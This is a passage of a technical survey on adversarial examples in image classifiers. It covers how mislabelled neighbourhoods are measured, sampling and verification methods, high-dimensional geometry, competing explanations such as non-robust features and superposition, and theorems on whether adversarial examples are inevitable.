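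Other researchers have looked at whether each class forms one connected region. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) took all the test pictures of ships that a network labelled correctly and drew a straight line between every pair. 89% of the lines stayed within the class "ship", and one or more of those lines formed a path between every pair. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) gives evidence that a loop inside a class region bounds a surface that also lies inside it, and so does not go round a hole in the region.

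If every class had exactly one region, Fort's network would have 1,000 regions in all of image space. The path experiment doesn't establish that each class has only one, because it links ordinary pictures of a class to each other and could miss a small pocket that contains none of them. One region might also enter a picture's neighbourhood at many separate places. Fort counts only areas of high confidence, and one region can contain several of these.

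Theory doesn't settle the question either. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) reports that networks built from a common piecewise-linear unit can have disconnected class regions only if some layer has more units than the input has numbers. The first layer of a ResNet-50 outputs 802,816 numbers, more than the 150,528 it takes in, so this result neither rules out disconnected regions nor shows that any exist.

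Nobody knows how many class regions surround a typical picture, and Fort's number is better read as a count of the label patterns that a shared change can produce. (Salvatore and colleagues study the dimension of high-confidence regions, not their number.) Fort's practical point, that nobody can add all the mislabelled neighbours to a training set, doesn't depend on the estimate, because even one region can contain too many. Suppose that 333 colour values of a single adversarial example can each take either of two adjacent levels, in any combination, while the image stays within the budget and keeps its wrong label. The region then contains at least 2³³³, or about 10¹⁰⁰, mislabelled neighbours.

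### Measuring the mislabelled share

Most counts of mislabelled neighbours are given as a share of the neighbourhood. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) lists this share as one of four ways to measure robustness. The other three are whether any adversarial example exists, how far an image can change without being misclassified, and how high the loss can rise.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual definition of the mislabelled share, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still uses it. For a neighbour x, let s(x) be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The definition counts x as mislabelled if s(x) is at least zero, so a tie is an error. The mislabelled share is the probability that this happens when x is drawn from a chosen distribution over the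 neighbourhood, most simply the uniform one.

The easiest way to estimate the mislabelled share is to draw neighbours at random and count the errors. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 229 trained networks. The results below are for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. The middle row is the method of Robey and colleagues, which trains the network to keep the mislabelled share small. The third and fourth columns cover only images that the network labels correctly before any change.

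| Training method | Clean accuracy | Random neighbours labelled correctly | Pictures with at least 99% of neighbours correct | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 89.82% | 0.0% |
| Probabilistically robust | 89.91% | 98.67% | 92.56% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 98.01% | 46.34% |

On average, the ordinary network mislabels about one in 42 random neighbours of a picture, but its accuracy under attack is zero. Adversarial training cuts the mislabelled share to about one in 270 and raises accuracy under attack to 46%.

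Adversarial training also scores best in the fourth column, whereas Robey and colleagues found that their own method did best on the same requirement. Much of the disagreement comes from which pictures are counted. Zhang and colleagues point out that Robey and colleagues' code included pictures that the network had mislabelled from the start. If we multiply the fourth column by clean accuracy, to get a share of all test pictures, the order reverses: 85.2% for ordinary training, 83.2% for the probabilistic method and 82.2% for adversarial training. Anyone comparing two defences on this measure should check which version each paper reports.

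Random sampling can easily miss rare errors. If a classifier labels a thousand randomly drawn neighbours correctly, the share it mislabels could still be one in a million, or zero. The errors may also be clustered. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that inputs which mislead a trained agent can cluster in small regions that ordinary testing is unlikely to reach. Their agents navigate mazes and rooms instead of classifying photographs, but the sampling problem is the same.

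### Exact counts

A program can in principle count every error. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) do this with a verifier, a program that proves whether a given box of inputs contains an error. They use it to check whether the box contains any errors and whether it contains any correct answers. If it contains both, they cut the box in half and check each half, continuing until every box is entirely right or entirely wrong. Adding up the inputs in the wrong boxes gives the exact count. In their example, a tiny network takes two inputs between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, which makes 101 × 101 = 10,201 possible inputs. It fails on 8,951 of them, or 87.7%.

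The time needed for exact counting rises very quickly. Marzari and colleagues prove that the counting problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In their tests on networks with two hidden layers of 32 units, exact counting took more than three hours with two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours with five.

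Their faster method, CountingProVe, gives a range instead of an exact count. It samples some errors, cuts the box so that about half of them fall on each side, keeps one side at random, and repeats this until the box is small enough to count the errors in it exactly. It then scales up that count to estimate the share of errors in the original box. A single run may overestimate the share, so the method shrinks each estimate slightly and takes the lowest of 350 runs. This gives a lower bound that is correct with at least 99% probability. Applying the same procedure to the correct answers gives an upper bound. For a network with ten inputs, the method placed the share of errors between 74.25% and 77.23% after five hours.

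This improves considerably on the exact method, but a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs rather than ten. A range about three percentage points wide is also too coarse for image classifiers, because we often need to know whether the share is one in a billion or far less.

### Boundary volume

Sampling can also measure how much of the space near a picture lies close to a boundary between classes. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, draw 100,000 random points around the training pictures, apply a very small one-step attack to each, and record the fraction whose label changes. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the points lie within 0.05 of a training picture in every colour value (about 13 levels), and the attack moves each value by 0.0025, less than one level. The volume of this thin layer around the boundary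 is approximately proportional to the area of the boundary inside it, by a formula Hermann Weyl published in 1939.

With 100,000 points, the chance that the estimate is off by 0.01 or more is at most about 2 in a billion, whatever the number of dimensions. This makes the method practical for images, and Burfitt and colleagues used it to compare networks trained with different settings. The convolutional networks with the best test accuracy tended to have nearly the least boundary around their training images. The pattern was less consistent for simpler, fully connected networks.

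The measurement has two drawbacks for a defender. First, it counts points near a boundary on either side, so it could be zero for a neighbourhood that the classifier mislabels completely. Second, an error of 0.01 is harmless when the quantity is around 0.2 but makes the estimate useless when the quantity is 10⁻²⁰. Measuring something that rare by direct sampling would take around 10²⁰ points.

### Sampling rare errors

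Webb and colleagues avoid this problem with multi-level splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a sequence of fairly common ones. They typically use 10,000 points at a time and proceed as follows.

1. Draw the points at random from the neighbourhood and compute s(x) for each.
2. Find the value of s that the highest-scoring tenth of the points reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the surviving points until there are 10,000 again.
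4. Move each copy at random many times (1,000 times in one of their tests), rejecting any move that takes s below the current value.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a tenth of the points have s above zero, then multiply the fractions from all the rounds.

Each round reduces the estimate by a factor of ten, so estimating a share of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ takes about 100 rounds. With these settings, that requires around a billion runs of the network, whereas plain sampling would need about 10¹⁰⁰.

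Webb and colleagues first tried the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 questions about this network and shown that errors existed in 172 of them. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed the errors in eight of those 172 cases. Splitting found an error in all 172 and typically took three seconds instead of three minutes. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes), the two methods agreed wherever the share was large enough for plain sampling to work. For much smaller shares, there was no independent figure to check splitting against. Splitting needed more random moves per round on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST to reach the same accuracy, which is a reason for some caution about larger pictures.

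The procedure would never stop in a neighbourhood with no errors, so Webb and colleagues end it when the estimate falls below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, and report the share as zero. This is more than reasonable for accidental errors, because nobody will ever draw enough random neighbours to find one that rare. It does not rule out an attack, because a share just below the cutoff would still leave about 10³⁶⁷¹ errors among the 10³⁷⁸⁰ neighbours.

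| Mislabelled share | Mislabelled neighbours | Average number of random draws to find one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10³⁷⁷⁸ | 100 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 10³⁷⁷¹ | 10⁹ |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 10³⁶⁸⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 10⁻³⁷⁷⁹ | 10 | 10³⁷⁷⁹ |

If a share of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the neighbours is mislabelled, there are still 10³⁶⁸⁰ mislabelled neighbours for a gradient search to find. A share just under the cut-off leaves about 10³⁶⁷¹. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that, against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are, and that their method can miss errors whose total probability is below the cut-off.

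Lowering the cut-off to 10⁻³⁷⁸⁰ would not turn the estimate into a proof. It would take some 3,780 rounds, or about 40 billion runs of the network, which is a lot of computation but not an absurd amount. But the points reach an error only by moving through neighbours with steadily higher values of s. If a pocket of errors lies among neighbours that the classifier labels correctly by a wide margin, all 10,000 points may move elsewhere, and the method would estimate the share of errors as zero even though the neighbourhood contains an adversarial example.

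## Why mislabelled neighbours are close yet random sampling rarely finds them

Random changes within the budget rarely mislead an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, yet attacks find a mislabelled neighbour for every picture. Both can happen because, in many dimensions, a neighbourhood can be almost free of errors and still have one very close to the original picture. We tend to imagine neighbourhoods in three dimensions, where a flat boundary that cuts off 1% of a ball's volume lies 88% of the way from the centre to the surface. In 3,072 dimensions, such a boundary lies only about 4% of the way out.

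### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the colour values. Suppose the weights have an average size of m and each of the D values may move by ε. An attacker who moves every value in the harmful direction shifts the score by εmD, because all the small contributions add up. If the directions are random, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is εm√D for weights of equal size. The attacker's shift is √D times as large, which is about 55 times for CIFAR-10 and 388 times for ImageNet. Unequal weights reduce this ratio, to about 44 for CIFAR-10 if the weights follow a bell curve.

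We can calculate exactly how rare a harmful random change is in a simple case. Suppose all 3,072 weights have size 1, every value moves up or down by exactly ε, and the correct class leads by half the largest shift an attacker can cause.

1. Each value has two options, so there are 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, sign patterns.
2. If k signs agree with the attack, the other 3,072 − k work against it, and the lead falls by (2k − 3,072)ε.
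3. The largest possible fall is 3,072ε, so the lead is 1,536ε. The label flips if 2k − 3,072 is at least 1,536, which means that k must be at least 2,304, or three quarters of the signs.
4. The number of patterns with exactly 2,304 agreeing signs is 3,072! / (2,304! × 768!), or about 2.9 × 10⁷⁴⁸.
5. Each additional agreeing sign cuts the number of patterns to about a third or less, so adding up all the cases from 2,304 to 3,072 multiplies the figure by about 1.5. The total is 4.3 × 10⁷⁴⁸, or roughly 10⁷⁴⁹.
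6. Dividing by the number of patterns gives a share of about 10⁻¹⁷⁶.

No feasible amount of random sampling would find one of these patterns, but an attacker who knows the weights can write one down immediately and needs only half the budget to flip the label. Sampling fails because the image has so many dimensions. With four colour values instead of 3,072, five of the 16 patterns would flip the label, and with 16 values about 4% would.

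Real linear classifiers have this weakness. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the digits. After they took a single step, shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the direction of the gradient's sign, it misclassified 99%.

### What errors in noise reveal about distance

The same geometry lets us estimate the distance to the nearest error from how often noise causes one. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier mislabels. If the boundary is flat, the L2 distance d to the nearest error is

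d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability back into t. The formula works because only the part of the noise directed straight at the boundary can move the image across it, and that part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions.

For example, with σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. The noise has a typical length of σ√D, which is 0.1 × 55.4 = 5.5 for CIFAR-10, so the error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. In three dimensions the typical noise length would be only 0.17, less than the distance to the error. To keep the nearest error outside the usual L2 budget of 0.5, a classifier with a flat boundary would have to mislabel fewer than about three in ten million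 of these noisy copies.

A similar calculation converts the mislabelled share of an L∞ neighbourhood into a distance from the image to the boundary. A value drawn uniformly from the 17 levels allowed by a budget of 8/255 has a standard deviation of 4.9 levels. If all 3,072 values have equal weight, their combined shift has a standard deviation of 4.9 × 55.4, or about 272 levels. If 1% of the neighbours are mislabelled, the boundary is 2.33 × 272, or about 632 levels away. An attacker can therefore reach it by moving 632 of the values by one level each, an average of 0.2 levels across all 3,072 values. The other rows below come from the same model, though the last requires a more exact calculation than the bell curve gives.

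| Share of random neighbours mislabelled | Average change per colour value that flips the label |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 levels |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.5 levels |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 1.9 levels |
| 10⁻⁴⁸² | 4 levels |

Even in the last row, the attacker uses only half the budget.

Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula describes them. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. They did this for ordinary networks, networks trained on noisy pictures and one adversarially trained network, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Most results were close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors somewhat further away than predicted.

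Individual pictures can differ more from the formula's prediction. When noise with σ = 0.08 was added to one panda photograph, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 from the photograph, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189, while a typical noisy copy was 31.4 away. But an attack aimed at any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance the formula predicts for the poodle.

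Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are about as close as we should expect, given how often networks misclassify noisy images. This is persuasive for most of the networks they tested, but an adversarially trained MNIST network was an exception. It became more robust to small changes without getting better at handling noise, because its decision boundary was far from flat. The link between noise errors and distance also underlies randomized smoothing, a method of proving that every neighbour within a given distance gets the same label.

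### How many directions lead to an error

The gradient gives the shortest route to a flat boundary, but a longer step can cross it in other directions. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) calculated how many of these directions can be perpendicular to one another. If the boundary is at a fraction α of the allowed L2 distance, the maximum is 1/α², rounded down, or the number of dimensions D if that is smaller. For example, a boundary at a fifth of the allowed distance can be reached in up to 25 perpendicular directions. The limit follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because each direction must have a component of at least α along the gradient, and the squares of those components cannot add up to more than 1.

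On MNIST, with an L2 budget of 5, a fully connected network had an average of 44 such directions per picture, and over 200 for the most vulnerable pictures. About 25 of the 44 also misled a second network. Of random changes drawn only from combinations of these directions, 99% misled the first network and 89% the second. Two convolutional networks were less vulnerable. The first had about 15 such directions, and about two of these also misled the second.

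The mislabelled neighbours therefore form a broad region, so an attacker does not have to hit one exact point. But 44 directions are few compared with the 784 dimensions of an MNIST picture. A random change is spread over all 784, so little of it points towards the boundary. Tramèr and colleagues confirmed that the boundary was nearest in the attack's direction, further away towards a picture of another class, and furthest in random directions.

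### Testing networks with larger noise

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call this contrast the paradox of apparent stability. Suppose a picture is at distance d from a flat boundary, and we draw a random change uniformly from a ball of radius r around it. They prove that the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

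½ (1 − d²/r²)^(D/2)

For CIFAR-10, this is about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ when the noise radius is five times the distance to the boundary, and about one in ten million when it is ten times that distance.

They also measured the effect by finding, for each picture, the smallest change along the gradient that flipped the label, then trying 2,000 random changes from balls of two, five and ten times that size. The noise columns below show how many of the vulnerable pictures had their label flipped by at least one random change. The first three rows are medians over networks that each distinguish two classes. Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothing.

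| Test pictures | Dimensions | Attack succeeded | Noise, 2× | Noise, 5× | Noise, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | not tested | not tested | 2.5% |

Random noise finds far fewer errors than the attack, and the gap is largest for ImageNet, which has by far the most dimensions. But noise still finds many more errors than the theorem allows for a flat boundary at the measured distance. For CIFAR-10 at ten times that distance, 2,000 draws should find an error for at most one picture in 5,000, but they found one for 41% of pictures.

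A likely reason is that the attack tried only one direction per picture and so overestimated the distance. If the true nearest error were half as far away, each draw would have about a 0.3% chance of finding an error, and 2,000 draws would almost certainly find one. The boundary may also curve over such long distances. The experiment therefore supports the general claim about noise better than it supports the exact formula.

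Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which the paradox disappears. A ball of radius 1 in a high number of dimensions, D, is cut in half, with one class in each half. Most points lie within about 1/√D of the cut. Noise of length r moves a point towards or away from the cut by about r/√D, so it flips labels at a steady rate however large D is. If a gap of fixed width separates the halves, random errors become exponentially rare as D grows, because the noise moves points less and less far across the gap. The gap makes a classifier more reliable under random noise, but it also makes the remaining errors harder to find by random testing.

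### Predictive patterns that people do not use

The argument so far explains why random noise misses errors that an attack finds, but not why the boundary is so close. Suppose one class consists of dark pictures with all values near 64, and the other of bright pictures with all values near 192. A linear classifier can add up the values and put the boundary at an average of 128. An attacker then has to move every value by about 64 levels, eight times the usual budget, however many dimensions there are, because the sum's distance from the boundary grows with D as fast as the attack's effect on the sum.

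Tanay and Griffin's *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) makes this objection to the linear explanation and defines classes of images on which linear models do not have the problem. A full explanation has to cover why the margin is small for real photographs. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, describes a simple answer for networks with random weights. A random weighted sum of the colour values tends to be small because most of its terms cancel, so a small coordinated change can reverse its sign. But trained weights are not random, so they need another explanation.

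In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label well but that a small change can reverse. They call these patterns non-robust features, where a feature is any number computed from the picture. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if an attacker can remove or reverse that correlation within the budget.

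A made-up example shows how such a feature can arise. Suppose every colour value tends to be two levels above some midpoint for one class and two levels below it for the other, with independent random variation of 20 levels. A single value predicts the class correctly only 54% of the time. But over 3,072 values, the two-level differences add up to 6,144 levels, while the random variation adds up to only about 1,100. A classifier that uses the total would make an error about once in 67 million pictures. An attacker can still reverse the label by moving each value by slightly more than two levels, whereas random changes of ±8 levels typically shift the total by only 443. (In real photographs, nearby pixels vary together, so averaging them removes less of the variation.)

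The best evidence for this account comes from an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They took each CIFAR-10 training picture, chose a target class, altered the picture slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it as that class. To a person, almost the whole altered training set looks mislabelled. The researchers then trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

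| How they chose the target class | Accuracy on ordinary test pictures |
|---|---|
| No alteration, true labels | 95.3% |
| At random | 63.3% |
| By a fixed rule, such as every cat becoming a dog | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. In the last row, anything a person can see in the training pictures points to the wrong class, so the small alterations must have carried information that also helps to classify real photographs. Networks that learn the same faint patterns should share the same weakness, which may explain why adversarial examples often mislead several networks. Ilyas and colleagues found that the original network's adversarial examples most often misled the types of network that learned most from the altered pictures.

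Several research groups responded to this work in the online journal *Distill*. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initial sceptics eventually replicated and extended the results. Two criticisms limit what the results prove. Gabriel Goh showed that, with random targets, a little of the accuracy could come from visible features that the alteration had slightly strengthened. This doesn't explain the result with a fixed rule, because visible features would then lower the accuracy. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and that teach a new network nothing useful. Non-robust features therefore cause some adversarial examples but, as Ilyas and colleagues accept, not necessarily all of them.

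### Boundaries that pass close to the photographs

Two other explanations start from the observation that photographs occupy a small part of image space. Most combinations of colour values look like static, and those that look like photographs lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. The training images all come from this region, so training does little to constrain where the classifier's boundary lies elsewhere.

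Tanay and Griffin argue that the boundary between classes leans towards the surface containing the pictures. Suppose all the pictures lie on a horizontal line, with one class at −1 and the other at +1. A vertical boundary through 0 is at distance 1 from both. If the boundary tilts until it is six degrees from the line, it still separates the classes perfectly, but its distance from each falls to about 0.1. The shortest route across the boundary now leads almost straight off the line, into a region with no photographs. In their analysis, strong regularisation (a penalty on complex solutions) produces a classifier that picks the class with the nearest average picture and has the weakest adversarial examples. With very little regularisation, the boundary tilts to fit the training data too closely, and strong adversarial examples appear.

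This gives a clear mechanism, and a simple remedy for linear classifiers, but it is harder to apply to neural networks because the mathematics covers only the linear case. The role it gives to overfitting also fits poorly with the experiment on altered labels, where patterns learned from adversarial examples worked on new photographs. A boundary might still tilt to use faint but real patterns, which would make the two accounts compatible. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt.

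In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) extend the idea to curved boundaries. They propose that training first pulls the boundary close to the whole surface of photographs, then makes shallow dents in the boundary so that it passes just below the pictures of one class and just above those of the other. A short step perpendicular to the surface then crosses the boundary. The change looks like noise because it does not lead towards real pictures of the new class.

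Shamir and colleagues observed both stages directly in small networks with two or three input dimensions. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test pictures to the boundary fell quickly at first and then fluctuated. The researchers also approximated the surface of photographs with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, and restricted attacks to directions along the surface or away from it. Attacks away from the surface needed only slightly larger changes than unrestricted attacks did. Attacks along it needed much larger changes and produced visible features of the target class, such as parts of an airplane repainted to look like a bird.

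The main objection is that nobody can inspect the boundary of a large network in thousands of dimensions, so the evidence for dents in real networks is indirect. Shamir and colleagues also leave open why adversarial examples transfer between networks. And an image can leave the surface without being misclassified. If the surface has 100 dimensions, about 97% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture lead away from it. Random noise therefore moves the picture mostly away from the surface, yet rarely across the boundary. The account needs the linear argument to explain why only a coordinated change crosses it.

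The altered-label experiment is consistent with both dents and non-robust features. Shamir and colleagues point out that each altered picture has crossed the old boundary and received the label of its new side, so a new network that fits these pictures should form a boundary close to the old one. They regard the two accounts as complementary, with non-robust features corresponding to directions away from the surface. But Ilyas and colleagues expect adversarial training to make a network use different features, while Shamir and colleagues expect it to produce much the same boundary with deeper dents.

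### Interference between features inside a network

Gorton and Lewis (2025) wrote in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there was still no consensus on the mechanism. They propose a fourth account, based on superposition. A network layer in superposition represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction and letting those directions overlap slightly. Ordinary pictures activate few features at once, so the overlaps do little harm. An attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their overlaps add up to a large false signal for another feature. This resembles the linear argument, but the small contributions add up inside the network as well as across the pixels.

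To test the idea, Gorton and Lewis trained toy networks to store 100 features in 20 units and varied how many features were active at once. Networks with more overlap were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped in one arrangement where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions along the same line. Adversarial training reduced the overlap. The toy networks reconstruct lists of numbers rather than classify photographs, so Gorton and Lewis also examined ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet. They could not measure overlap in these directly, so they tested how well a second network could reconstruct each one's internal signals from a small number of features. Reconstruction was better for more robust networks, which suggests less overlap. An attack using projected gradient descent raised the number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, while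 a one-step attack barely changed it.

The toy experiments are good evidence of cause and effect because Gorton and Lewis could change overlap and robustness separately. In the real networks they could change only robustness, so they cannot say how much of the vulnerability comes from overlap. Their account could be compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account, since the overlapping features may be the same faint, useful patterns. If overlap is the main cause, a network of a given size can become robust only by representing fewer features, which would help explain why defended networks are less accurate on unaltered images.

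## Whether a classifier can label every neighbour correctly at all

In most of the explanations so far, the errors come from something a network learns, which a better network might avoid. In 2018 several research groups proved theorems that hold for every classifier, however it is trained. If those theorems covered photographs at the usual budgets, no defence could fully succeed. Whether they do depends on how the pictures of each class are spread through image space.

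### Almost every point is close to a large set

On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, the northern hemisphere and everything within a distance of 0.1 of it cover 55% of the surface. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, the same region covers all but at most one part in seven million. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each of the 3,072 coordinates is typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, in size. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so nearly the whole surface lies in a thin band around the equator.

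The same is true of any set that covers half the sphere. The isoperimetric inequality shows that, of all such sets, a hemisphere has the least surface close to it, so any other set has at least as much. This is an example of concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not tiny.

Suppose pictures of cats were spread evenly over such a sphere and a classifier labelled at most half of it "cat". The other labels would then cover at least half, so nearly every picture of a cat would be within 0.1 of a mislabelled point.

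### From a few errors to errors everywhere

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point was on. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. But a gradient search that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

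"Adversarial Spheres" proves that if a classifier mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√D, where Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function from the formula for noise. For D = 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this limit is 0.10. To double the distance, a classifier would have to cut its error rate below two in a million. The networks trained for the paper came close to the limit.

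The limit doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, and such a classifier exists for this task. *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) points out that a program can classify every point correctly by measuring its distance from the centre. With a threshold of 1.15, no change smaller than 0.15 can alter the answer. Gilmer and colleagues found that a network whose units square their inputs learned a perfect solution from unlimited data. When trained on only a million points, the same kind of network made no errors on 20 million random points, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that rules out errors.

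Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to every space in which measure concentrates. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of pictures. Suppose also that there is a distance b such that, for every set containing at least half of the pictures, fewer than 1% of pictures are b or more away from that set.

1. If more than half of all pictures were further than b from every error, they would form a set with at least half the pictures, and every error would be at least b away from it. That is impossible, because errors make up 1% of pictures and fewer than 1% can be that far away. So at least half of all pictures lie within b of an error.
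2. Those pictures are themselves a set with at least half of the total. More than 99% of all pictures therefore lie within b of that set, and so within 2b of an error.

If the colour values of a picture were independent, an attacker would need to change only a number of them proportional to √D to cause an error. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) adds that, in such spaces, an attacker could also find these errors in a reasonable time (polynomial in D), unless the classifier's error rate is negligible. But the values in a photograph are far from independent, and Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether measure concentrates for real images. Their theorem also requires that the classifier already make some errors, because they compare its answer with the true label of the altered picture, so the theorem does not apply to a perfect classifier.

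### A bound that includes perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, removed that exception by counting any change away from the original label as a success for the attacker. They treat pictures as points in a cube with D dimensions, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that the classifier gives the label "cat" to at most half the cube. Let U be the highest density that pictures of cats reach anywhere in the cube, where an even spread has density 1. A random picture of a cat is then either mislabelled or within an L2 distance ε of a picture with another label, with probability at least

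1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The theorem as originally printed has 2π in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, identified this as a misprint and took the version above from the proof. The following calculation is for images of CIFAR-10 size that are spread evenly over the cube.

1. An even spread means that U = 1. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of ε = 1.74.
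2. πε² is 9.5, and exp(−9.5) is about 0.000075.
3. 2πε is 10.9, and 0.000075 divided by 10.9 is about 0.000007.

At most about seven pictures in a million would be labelled correctly and have no adversarial example. At the usual L2 budget of 0.5, at least 85% would still be mislabelled or have an adversarial example. A similar theorem covers attacks that change only a few values. If pictures of this size are evenly spread, an attacker who can freely set 128 of the 3,072 values succeeds at least 99% of the time.

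None of this covers the L∞ budget of 8/255, because an attacker with an L2 budget of 1.74 can move some values much further than eight levels. The formula also holds for L∞ distances, but with ε = 8/255 its lower bound on the probability is −4, which is uninformative because a probability is never negative. Shafahi and colleagues show that a better proof could not improve this bound by much. Suppose pictures of random static are split into two classes by whether the first colour value is in the upper or lower half of its range. A classifier that reads this one value makes no errors, and a change of eight levels can alter its answer for only about 6% of pictures.

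The larger problem is U, which equals 1 only if every possible picture is equally likely, and almost all possible pictures look like static. With ε = 1.74, the bound becomes empty once U passes about 146,000, meaning that the theorem no longer settles the matter. A small restriction on the pictures can push U past that point. If pictures of cats were random static that never used the brightest of the 256 levels, they would fill only (255/256)³⁰⁷² of the cube, or about one part in 167,000, so U would be about 167,000. Such pictures would be no safer in practice, though. If no class used that level, we could apply the theorem to the slightly smaller cube and get nearly the same guarantee as before.

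### Pictures from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, replaced the even spread with the more realistic assumption that images come from a generator, a program that turns a list of d random bell-curve numbers into an image. The generator has to be smooth, meaning that changing the list by a distance t changes the image by at most Lt for some constant L. Concentration of measure applies to the lists and, because the generator is smooth, to the images as well. If no class makes up more than half of the images, a change of length 2L is enough to alter the label of more than 80% of them.

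If the images are scaled so that their average length matches that of the lists, that average is at least √(d − 1). With L = 1 and d = 100, the required change is about a fifth of a typical image's length, which people would probably notice. With d = 10,000, it is only about a fiftieth.

The limit for CIFAR-10 was estimated with a generator that uses 100 random numbers. For at least a quarter of its pictures, some change of no more than 10% of the picture's length must alter the label, whatever the classifier. For an adversarially trained network, the corresponding figure was only 0.2%. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a mid-grey CIFAR-10 picture has a length of 27.7, and 10% of that is about 2.8, several times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. The theorem still rules out a perfect defence for pictures from a smooth generator, however small the budget. Such a generator can turn one picture gradually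 into another with a different label, so some pictures must lie very close to the point where the label changes. But the share that must be vulnerable shrinks with the budget. If changes to the picture are proportional to changes to the 100 numbers, the share is only about 5% at a budget of 0.5, so the theorem doesn't rule out a defence that covers up to 95% of this generator's pictures.

### Classes that fill almost none of the space

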